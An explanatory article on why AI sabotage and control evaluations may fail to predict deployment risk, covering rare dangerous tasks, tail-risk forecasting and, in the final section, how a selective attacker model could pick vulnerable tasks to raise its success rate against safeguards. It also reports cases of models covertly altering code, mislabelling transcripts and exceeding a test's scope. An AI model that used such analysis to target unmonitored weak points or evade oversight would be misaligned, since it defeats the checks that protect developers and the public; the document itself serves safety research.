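# Uneven and correlated attack opportunities: why AI safety tests may not predict deployment risk

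## What does a safety test assume about the tasks that come later?

AI developers increasingly let their systems write software, run experiments and operate computers with little human review. Before deploying a system in such a role, they may test how often a deliberate attempt at sabotage would get past the planned safeguards. The test covers hundreds or thousands of tasks, and the deployment will cover far more. Extrapolating from one to the other usually means treating the test tasks as a random, representative and independent sample of the later ones. Reliability engineers and drug-safety researchers extrapolate in the same way, and they have long experience of how much they can infer from a test with no failures.

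### Sabotage and control evaluations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defined sabotage in its February 2026 risk report as a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic's example is a model that alters the results of AI safety research. Milder cases already occur in simulations. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described experimental scenarios in which some of the most capable models covertly changed code, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream.

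Only some tasks are attack opportunities, meaning tasks on which a system trying to cause harm would have some chance of doing so unnoticed. Rewriting the code that checks passwords gives such a system a much better chance than tidying the layout of a web page.

A control evaluation is a test in which a model, told to attempt harm, works under the safeguards planned for deployment. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, describe the procedure in five steps, which they adapt from earlier work by Tomek Korbak and colleagues:

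1. The developer specifies the safeguards, for example a second AI system that monitors the first.
2. Evaluators build a stand-in for the deployment, with comparable tasks, tools and permissions.
3. A red team, whose job is to play the attacker, prepares a substitute model, typically by training it to attack when circumstances allow.
4. The substitute works through the tasks with the safeguards running, and the evaluators record how many attacks succeed.
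5. The evaluators extrapolate from that record to the deployment.

Dassanayake and colleagues focus on AI systems that manipulate employees, so their stand-in also needs human volunteers or other AI systems to play the employees. The steps are otherwise the same as for code sabotage.

### How often a system attacks, and how often an attack works

A control evaluation measures a success rate, the share of attempted attacks that cause the intended harm before anyone catches them. Measuring how often the deployed system would attempt harm of its own accord requires a different kind of test, because in a control evaluation the evaluators tell the model to attack.

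Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives one recent figure for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This is the rate of unsanctioned action in one unusual setting. The safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were switched off, so the figure does not estimate how often such actions would succeed against those safeguards.

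Evaluators can also measure attempts with honeypots, simulated situations that give a system both an opportunity and an incentive to misbehave. Dassanayake and colleagues note that the main question in these tests is whether the system starts an attack unprompted, and that whether the attack succeeds is secondary. They say the method's main weakness is that a system may behave well only because it recognises the simulation. Current models can sometimes tell a test from real use. A control evaluation avoids part of this difficulty because it assumes the system will attempt an attack.

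Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates claims about whether its models have dangerous misalignment (roughly, behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) from claims about whether safeguards would limit the resulting harm. The company expresses each risk as the product of the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nothing prevents. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this formula in his blog review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, and accepts it as an accounting identity that is useful if somebody can measure the terms.

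Suppose a deployment will contain 100,000 tasks, the system attacks on one task in a thousand, and 5% of attacks succeed. That makes 100 attacks and about five successes. This estimate holds only if the attacked tasks are, on average, as hard to exploit as the tested ones. A selective attacker, one that acts only where its chances look good, would break that condition.

### Independent and identically distributed tasks

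Suppose evaluators draw 1,000 tasks at random from the pool of all tasks the deployment will ever produce, run an attack on each and count the successes. This sampling is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) because every task comes from the same pool and no draw affects another. The attack's success rate across the whole pool is *p*.

Because all the draws come from the same pool, the rate in the test equals *p* on average. Because no draw affects another, lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel, so the typical distance between the test's rate and *p* shrinks as the test grows. This distance is called the standard error, and for *n* test tasks it is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). Evaluators can use it to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range around the observed rate. If they repeated the whole test many times with fresh draws, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true *p*.

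The same assumption allows a forecast. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1−*p*. Over *N* independent attacks the probability that all of them fail is (1−*p*)^*N*, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 5%, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 99.4%. Even if *p* is one in 100,000, a deployment with 100,000 attacked tasks has a 63% chance of at least one successful attack.

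The calculation assumes that deployment tasks come from the same pool as the test tasks, in the same proportions. Tasks within the pool can differ from one another. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on every task in one pool, and in another pool always works on 5% of tasks and never on the rest, then *p* is the same for a task drawn at random from either pool. Evaluators can rarely ensure that the test and deployment tasks match, because they run the test before deployment and have to write or collect tasks that they expect to be similar.

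Estimates of how often a system attempts harm also depend on which situations are sampled. In February 2026, Anthropic considered whether a model might adopt a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations. It said its argument against this possibility was somewhat weaker than its argument against consistently dangerous goals, and depended more on exactly which scenarios it had tested.

### What a clean result proves

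Evaluators hope to see no successful attacks, but that result would not show that the true success rate *p* is zero. If the attacks are independent, the probability of seeing no successes in *n* attacks is (1−*p*)^*n*. This probability equals 5% when *p* is very nearly 3/*n*, and at any higher rate more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one success. Seeing no successes in *n* attacks therefore puts *p* below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

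Drug-safety researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that the rule entered the medical literature in 1975, and that regulators' guidance now prefers it to counts of spontaneous reports when a company has to state how common such a side effect is. Because 3/*n* is an upper limit, it can make a side effect that nobody observed look more common than it is. A bound from a clean control evaluation can be misread in the same way, because a small test produces a high bound even when the safeguards are excellent.

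| Test attacks, none successful | Upper bound on *p* (95% confidence) | Successes the bound still allows in 100,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

A perfect score on 1,000 tasks is therefore compatible with about 300 successful attacks in a deployment of 100,000 tasks, if the system attacks on every task.

The rule also assumes that the test would have detected a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any trial that reports no harm how thorough the methods for detecting it were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A control evaluation can miss failures in a similar way if its red team is weak. If the substitute model attacks less skilfully than the deployed system could, a thousand failed attacks bound only the substitute's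 success rate.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined how much testing it would take to show that flight-control software meets its safety requirements. They made the favorable assumption that the chance of failure is constant on each input, which leads to the same formula, 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. They add in a footnote that if the chance varied over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of the mission, which would require even more testing.

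Their main example is a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. It would average about ten billion hours between failures, so to see one failure, testers would on average need to run one copy for over 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so a convincing test would take longer.

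Butler and Finelli used published data to examine whether developers could get around this by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. From a fitted trend, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the one-in-a-billion standard. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing if the trend continued that far, and no experiment could confirm that it would. Developers who patch their safeguards after every successful test attack and extrapolate the falling success rate rely on the same kind of trend.

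The requirements for AI deployments are less strict, though still very hard to meet. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a deployment with 100,000 attacked tasks has at most a 1% chance of even one success. The rate *p* then has to be below about one in ten million, and by the rule of three the test needs some 30 million attacks without a success. In general, this standard requires about 300 times as many test attacks as the deployment will contain real ones. If the system would attack on only one in a thousand of those tasks, 30,000 test attacks without a success would be enough, but the argument would then depend on an estimate of how often the system attacks, which is hard to measure for the reasons above.

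Butler and Finelli did find one case in which testing could succeed. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only about 1.3 years. They gave this case little weight because slow systems usually also take longer to process each input. An AI agent that works for hours on a task looks like the usual slow system, since a realistic test of it also takes hours. They concluded that engineers must either accept a more modest reliability target or give up on proving the target by experiment, and they found neither option very appealing. An AI developer who gave up on proof by experiment would need other grounds for confidence, such as evidence that the system lacks the skills for a serious attack. All of these difficulties arise even with perfect i.i.d. sampling.

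### A test in 20 environments

Suppose a developer runs a control evaluation on 1,000 tasks, 50 from each of 20 software environments, where an environment is one codebase with its tools and permissions. The substitute model attempts an attack on every task. Fifty attacks succeed, all in the same environment. The deployment will contain 100,000 tasks.

A naive estimate pools all 1,000 attempts. Fifty succeeded, so the estimated success rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points and an exact 95% interval of about 3.7% to 6.5%. The developer would then expect about 5,000 successes, plus or minus somewhat more than 1,000, if the system attacked on every deployed task, and about five if it attacked on a random one in a thousand.

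The 5% success rate is an average across 20 environments. An attack worked on every task in one of them and on none in the other 19, so no single environment had a rate near 5%. If every task had carried the same 5% chance, independently of the others, the probability that all fifty successes would fall in one environment would be about 2 in 10^84. The average predicts the success rate in deployment only if the vulnerable environment and others like it make up one-twentieth of the work there.

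The 19 environments with no successes are also less reassuring than they look. For a single environment with no successes in 50 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on the success rate. Pooling all 19 gives no successes in 950 attempts and a bound of about 0.3%. The pooled bound is about twenty times lower only because it treats the environments as interchangeable, and the results from the twentieth environment mean that this assumption needs to be justified.

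### Extrapolation as a claim of its own

Dassanayake and colleagues ask for such a defence explicitly. Their framework concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular deployment will not carry unacceptable risk. A safety case based on a control evaluation has to establish first that the estimated probability of an unacceptable outcome lies below a chosen threshold. It must then establish that this estimate is an upper bound on the probability in the real deployment. They divide that second part into four claims:

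- The safeguards perform at least as well in deployment as in the stand-in.
- The real employees resist manipulation at least as well as the people or AI systems that played them.
- The red team attacks at least as capably as the deployed system could.
- "Extrapolation to deployment is conservative."

The extrapolation claim is separate because the other claims could all be true of the tested tasks even if deployment brought different tasks. A developer can support it by accounting for differences between the test and the deployment, and for an attacker that adapts. Alternatively, the developer can show a safety margin wide enough to keep the accumulated risk acceptable even if conditions shift.

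The framework is much more specific about the other three than about extrapolation, for which it states a requirement but doesn't specify a method. Its suggestions for the safeguards include running the test with some protections removed, and for the red team it suggests access to inside information. The safety margin doesn't easily make up for the missing method, because the margin a developer needs depends on how uneven the tasks are, and a pooled success rate doesn't show that.

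The naive reading of the 20-environment example can fail in four ways. First, the deployment may include a kind of work that none of the 20 environments resembles, with a weakness that no test attack could have found. Second, the system may select its targets, since one that can recognise the vulnerable environment has no reason to spread its attacks evenly over all 20. Third, the successful attacks may be correlated. If a single flaw let all fifty through, the developer has learned about only one flaw. Shared causes do occur in practice. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins into real outside systems, all of which happened in tests that the same partner had built. Fourth, the mix of tasks, the tools or the permissions may change after the test, so that the deployment gradually drifts away from the one the evaluators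 had in mind.

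## How can a test miss the few most dangerous tasks?

A developer can choose test tasks at random and still miss every task where sabotage would do the most damage. This can happen when those tasks are rare and the deployment is much larger than the test, even if no attacker selects targets and the work doesn't change afterward.

### A varied pool does not bias the average

Tasks drawn at random from a varied pool are i.i.d. even if they differ greatly from one another. Suppose 95% of a deployment's tasks concern web-page layout, where an attack works 1% of the time, and 5% concern password checks, where it works 40% of the time. The average success rate is 2.95%. A random test of 1,000 tasks will contain about 50 password tasks, give or take seven, and its success rate will usually be within about one percentage point of 2.95%, even if the evaluators don't know that the pool contains two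 kinds of task.

Variation does have a small effect on the chance of at least one success across a fixed list of tasks. Let *p*₁ to *p*_*N* be the chances of success on the *N* tasks in the list, and *m* their average. If the outcomes are independent, all the attacks fail with probability (1−*p*₁)(1−*p*₂)…(1−*p*_*N*). By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the *N*th root of this product is at most the ordinary average of its factors, which is 1−*m*. Raising both sides to the power *N* gives

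(1−*p*₁)(1−*p*₂)…(1−*p*_*N*) ≤ (1−*m*)^*N*.

The chance of at least one success is therefore at least 1−(1−*m*)^*N*, which is what it would be if every task had the average chance. It is higher whenever the tasks' chances differ.

Uneven risk across tasks usually makes only a slight difference to the probability of at least one success. With 100,000 tasks and an average chance of one in 100,000, the expected number of successes is one. If every task carries the same chance, the probability of at least one success is 63.2%. If ten tasks carry a 10% chance each and the rest carry none, it is 65.1%. The gap becomes large only when individual tasks are almost certain to let the attack through. If one task always does and the others never do, the probability is 100%. When the list of tasks is itself a random draw from a pool, the simple formula that gives every task the average chance is exactly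 right, because some lists happen to contain more risk than others.

### Tasks that are too rare for the test

The estimate in the password example was accurate because the test contained dozens of password tasks. Suppose instead that only one task in 10,000 is highly dangerous, meaning that an attack on it would almost certainly succeed and do serious damage. A random test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of containing none of these tasks, while a deployment of 100,000 tasks will contain about ten.

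| Share of tasks that are highly dangerous | Chance that 1,000 test tasks include none | Expected number in 100,000 deployment tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1 |

The test will often miss tasks rarer than about one in 1,000, while the deployment will usually include those more common than about one in 100,000. Tasks between these two frequencies can therefore appear in deployment without having appeared in the test, and this range widens as the deployment grows relative to the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example on the scale of a chat service. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion real prompts would include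 about a hundred.

The rule of three still holds here, because the ten dangerous tasks are well within the 300 successes that are still possible after a clean test of 1,000 attacks. But it is a mistake to treat the clean test as evidence that no such tasks exist, or to assume that the 300 possible successes would all be minor.

A test would need about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks to have a 95% chance of including even one highly dangerous task. Evaluators who know what the dangerous tasks look like can add more of them, but that doesn't help with dangers they fail to recognise.

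### Differences in the harm a success does

Rare tasks can cause most of the harm even when they barely affect the success rate. Suppose one task in 10,000 is highly dangerous. A successful attack does 10,000 units of harm on a dangerous task and one unit on an ordinary task, and attacks succeed on 90% of the dangerous tasks and 1% of the ordinary ones. The overall success rate is then 1.009%, compared with 1% without the dangerous tasks. The expected harm per attack is 0.91 units, and about 99% of it comes from the dangerous tasks.

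In about 90% of tests of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, the sample contains no dangerous task, and the evaluators estimate the harm at about 0.01 units per attack, some 90 times too low. In about 8% of tests, the sample contains one dangerous task and the attack on it succeeds, so the estimate is about 10 units, 11 times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but a developer usually runs only one, and almost no single test comes close to the true figure.

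The harm from a successful attack depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a June 2026 paper on insuring companies against the mistakes of AI agents (systems that use software tools to act on their own), proposes default weights for this. Reading or searching gets a weight of 0, writing to a file under version control gets 0.10, and writing to a file without saved versions gets 0.60. The weights are judgements rather than measurements, but they illustrate how much can depend on a detail of the environment, since the same edit counts six times as much when old versions aren't saved.

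*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, ranging from actions without side effects to making payments, submitting regulatory filings, changing access rights and creating more agents. Based on actions alone, the paper rates a fully autonomous read-only agent as less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. It also warns that several agents together can carry out composite actions that none could take alone. A test that scores each agent's tasks separately could miss such a combination even if its sample included every individual step.

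### How risk is spread across real agent tasks

Two large datasets from 2026 partly show how rare the dangerous tasks are in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from customers' use of its models. Claude classified the calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way.

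At a rate of 0.8%, a random sample of 1,000 actions would contain about eight irreversible ones, so the category as a whole is common enough to test. But the category is broad enough to include Anthropic's example, an email to a customer, which would usually do far less harm than deleting a company's only backup. The share of actions that could do severe and lasting damage must be smaller than 0.8%, but the data don't show how much smaller.

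The figures also describe actions rather than tasks. If irreversible actions were spread randomly across tasks, a task made up of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. If they were clustered in a few kinds of task, most tasks would contain none. Anthropic could not tell which is closer to the truth because it analysed each call in isolation and could not reliably link calls into longer tasks.

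Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of each action from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. The vast majority of actions were low-risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Building hidden ways to steal access keys averaged 6.0, though Anthropic believes that many actions of this sort were tests. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on the most complex. Anthropic cautions that its reassuring averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier".

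The second dataset, which Stein (2026) examined for the UK AI Security Institute in *How are AI agents used?*, covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents. By February 2026, tools that change something outside the agent, such as a file or an account, made up 65% of usage, up from 27% sixteen months earlier. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some carry out financial transactions. Stein measured usage by downloads, which don't show how often agents called a tool. Stein also measured stakes indirectly, using a survey that asked workers in the occupations the tools support how much their decisions matter.

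In Stein's data, tools that open up an unconstrained environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer, make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. An evaluator who drew tools at random from the catalogue would therefore test far fewer of these than one who drew them in proportion to use. Both samples would be random, but only the second would resemble what agents do.

Permissions are probably uneven as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) studied how software practitioners grant permissions to agents. Participants were comfortable with limited access that fitted the task but much more reluctant about deletion, privileged access and sensitive data, and some said they would never allow certain actions. These are stated preferences, which may differ from what people approve under deadline pressure. If practitioners act on these preferences, the most dangerous permissions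 will be concentrated in a minority of deployments, and a test that copies a typical set-up will leave them out.

*Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) found that success rates varied widely between tasks and that a separate test setting predicted safety poorly.

### Rare events on the road

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same difficulty earlier, although they have far more data. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that test vehicles would have to drive millions and possibly billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. According to a summary in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a fatal failure. This calculation is the rule of three, applied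 to miles instead of attacks.

Deployed fleets are now approaching that scale. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo's records in individual cities show why a clean record is stronger evidence when it covers more miles. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.2, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of a clean record. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious crashes in 51.8 million miles, where human drivers would have had nearly eight. At the human crash rate, the chance of that record is less than one in 2,000. The Los Angeles record is therefore strong evidence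 that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, while Atlanta's is weak evidence unless one assumes that results from other cities also apply there.

Rare events also come in many kinds. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, consider a developer who has recorded 100 million miles of driving. They point out that the recordings will miss many of the events that occur once in 100 million miles, and that together the missing events will occur much more often than once in 100 million miles. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring on average once per 100 million miles. About 370 kinds will be absent from the recordings, and cars will meet one of those 370 about once every 270,000 miles.

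This is a problem for developers who find and fix hazards one at a time. If the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, with a great many kinds that each occur very rarely, Koopman and Wagner expect that finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much. A developer who fixes every weakness a red team finds could have the same problem, because each fix removes one kind of attack opportunity but leaves the many kinds that nobody has found yet.

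Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that more driving adds little information for the same reason. Most miles are uneventful, so the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the events of interest become rarer. They say useful data should include near misses as well as crashes. Koopman and Wagner likewise want companies to monitor near misses after deployment, because these are usually much more common than accidents and show problems sooner.

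Failures and near misses are easier to count for cars than for AI sabotage. Car developers know fairly well what a crash is, and an injury or a deployed airbag is hard to overlook, whereas a successful act of sabotage may leave nothing for anyone to notice.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a kind of near miss to predict failures that never occurred in the test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. The paper calls a query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A test that records only whether each query failed does not capture this probability.

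Their method looks at the queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, since much of the risk often comes from these. It concentrates on the largest quantiles: the level that only one query in 100 exceeds, the level that only one in 1,000 exceeds, and so on. A deployment of 100,000 queries should contain about one that exceeds the one-in-100,000 level. A test of 1,000 queries cannot measure that level directly, so they extrapolate to it:

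1. They estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and puts very small probabilities on a more convenient scale.
3. They take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would exceed each one. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 would exceed the highest score.
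4. They plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
5. They extend the line to the share that matches the deployment, such as one in 100,000, read off the score there and convert it back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distribution. In the Gumbel family, the share of values above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises, so its logarithm falls along a straight line. They give reasons to expect this family here, but the main support for it is that the forecasts often worked.

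Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fitted line gives a score of −2.2 at one query in 100 and −2.0 at one in 1,000. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.012% and 0.062%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.2 to the score, so the line reaches −1.6 at one in 100,000, a probability of about 0.7%. The worst query in the deployment would be roughly eleven times as likely to cause a failure as the worst query in the test.

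Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They tested two Claude models and the base models from which these were trained. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query's score in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst scores. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it extrapolates mainly from ordinary queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, where an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

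| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Both methods make large errors. For the worst query, the Gumbel-tail method's error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. A forecast that extrapolates from ordinary queries therefore tends to understate the danger. With more test queries, the Gumbel-tail forecasts improved substantially, but the baseline's forecasts for the worst query barely changed.

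The earlier formula for a fixed list of unequal tasks gives the chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure, because many small chances add up.

In a second set of experiments, closer to the problem of sabotage, Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of instructions. The worst-case forecasts for individual questions missed the true probability by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points respectively when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the situation in which a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues note that answers to artificial multiple-choice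 questions may not reflect how a model behaves on open-ended tasks.

### Where the forecast breaks down

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and did not study cases where the distributions differ. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much.

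Most of their misuse results also rely on a stand-in for harm, the probability that the model produces one particular sentence the researchers wrote in advance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer, using another model as the judge. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful queries asked without special tricks. After 10,000 attempts per query, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

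Angell and colleagues also had an AI model reword the queries, much as different users might ask the same question. For one question put to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to about 1.5 in a thousand. Queries that look alike to a person can therefore differ enormously in risk, and an evaluator who judges by topic or appearance that the test covers the deployment could easily be wrong.

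They still obtained reliable forecasts of the worst case on new queries. But they split the reworded queries at random into a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every original question probably had versions in both. Their result supports using the method when deployment brings new wordings of familiar questions, but it is weaker evidence that the method works for new kinds of question.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested what happens when a rare kind of input is missing from the test. They divide the forecast's error into several parts. One is random noise from the small number of top scores. This noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. Another part comes from curvature, since the forecast can err in either direction if the true tail bends away from a straight line. A further part arises when the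 deployment contains a rare, riskier kind of input that the test happens to lack. The line then describes only the common inputs, which lowers the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum built an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They designed this experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on prompts from real users. Using a public collection of such prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low, even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

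A better statistical method may not solve this. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based on the common inputs can be accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model, with extra training that makes its worst failures follow the trend that the forecast extrapolates. In their two main experiments, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. They tested it only on the kinds of task included in the training, so it offers little protection against kinds of danger nobody has thought of.

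Applying the method to sabotage would also take a lot of compute. A control evaluation usually records one outcome per task, but forecasting requires the chance of success on each. With 1,000 tasks and 100 attempts at each, evaluators would have to run 100,000 attacks, and they would still see no success on most tasks where the chance is well below 1%. Each attempt can involve several hours of agent work, which takes far more compute to repeat than a short chat reply.

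Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme values, if the deployment is large enough. A close overall match between test and deployment is therefore weak evidence about the worst tasks, even when no attacker is looking for them.

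## What changes when an attacker chooses its tasks?

An attacker would look for the same dangerous tasks that a random test tends to miss. The 5% success rate in the 20-environment example comes from a substitute model that attacked on every task, whereas a selective attacker would skip most of them.

### Why the average answers the wrong question

Give each deployment task two numbers: *p*, the chance that an attack on it would succeed, and *a*, the chance that the system attacks on it. The expected number of attacks is the sum of *a* over all tasks, and the expected number of successes is the sum of *a* × *p*. The share of attacks that succeed is therefore

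(sum of *a* × *p*) / (sum of *a*) = *m* + cov(*a*, *p*) / *ā*.

Here *m* is the average of *p* over all tasks, and *ā* is the average of *a*. A control evaluation estimates *m*. The covariance, cov(*a*, *p*), is the average of *a* × *p* minus *ā* × *m*. If the system attacks at random, the covariance is zero and *m* is the right forecast. If the system attacks more often where attacks are more likely to work, the covariance is positive and *m* is too low.

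In the 20-environment example, an attacker that picks tasks at random succeeds 5% of the time, and one that recognises the vulnerable environment perfectly always succeeds. Suppose instead the attacker recognises 80% of the vulnerable tasks and wrongly picks 5% of the others. A deployment of 100,000 tasks contains 5,000 vulnerable ones. The attacker attacks 4,000 of these and 4,750 of the other 95,000, so 4,000 of its 8,750 attacks succeed, or about 46%.

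If the system attacked on one task in a thousand, it would make 100 attacks in this deployment, and the naive forecast was that about five would succeed. With the same number of attacks, the partly informed attacker would succeed about 46 times and the perfectly informed one all 100 times.

Choosing tasks helps an attacker only if the chance of success differs between them. If every task had a 5% chance, an attacker that knew those chances perfectly would still have a 5% success rate. The pooled result of a control evaluation would be 5% whether every task had that chance or the chances varied around that average, so it can't be used to tell how much an attacker could gain by choosing.

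The test can still limit the total number of successes when an attacker chooses its tasks. A selective attacker cannot succeed on more tasks than an equally skilled attacker would if it attacked on all of them and nobody stopped it. If none of 1,000 test attacks succeeds, the test allows at most about 300 successes in 100,000 tasks, however the attacker chooses among them. Scaling that limit down with the number of attacks would be wrong. If the system attacks only 100 times, the scaled limit is 0.3 successes, but all 100 attacks could succeed without contradicting the test.

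### When vulnerable tasks are rare

The attacker's success rate also depends on how common the vulnerable tasks are. In the table, the attacker still recognizes 80% of vulnerable tasks and mistakes 5% of the others for vulnerable ones, and only the share of tasks that are vulnerable changes.

| Share of tasks that are vulnerable | Success rate when attacking at random | Success rate with partial recognition |
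|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.16% |

An attacker that flags 80% of vulnerable tasks, but also 5% of the others, can multiply its success rate by at most 16, the ratio of 80% to 5%, by choosing only flagged tasks. When only one task in 10,000 is vulnerable, nearly all the tasks it chooses are false alarms.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, analysed the same problem for online fraud. Each attempt takes effort, and only some people, called viable targets, will ever pay. The scammer scores everyone on how promising they look and approaches those above a cut-off. In Herley's main example, a viable target gets a higher score than a non-viable one 90% of the time, and a success gains nine times what a failure loses. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable cut-off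 leads the scammer to approach 82% of the viable people and 18% of the others. If only one in 100 is viable, the same model implies a much stricter cut-off, at which the scammer approaches about 34% of the viable people and the number of victims falls about 24-fold.

Herley adds that a scammer learns to recognise viable targets by finding many of them, but finding them is hard without already knowing how to recognise them. An AI system would face a similar obstacle if it had to learn from its own attacks which tasks were vulnerable.

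The fraud model only partly applies to AI sabotage. A scammer loses an hour on a failed attempt, whereas an AI system might lose every later opportunity if its developer notices the attempt and withdraws the system. That possible loss is a reason for more restraint. But Herley's model also assumes that the attacker wants a profit and that the gain from each success is finite. Herley notes that an attacker with unlimited resources who put infinite value on each viable target would attack everyone. An AI system that valued one success far above anything it could lose would come close to that case.

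### The dispute over the risk formula

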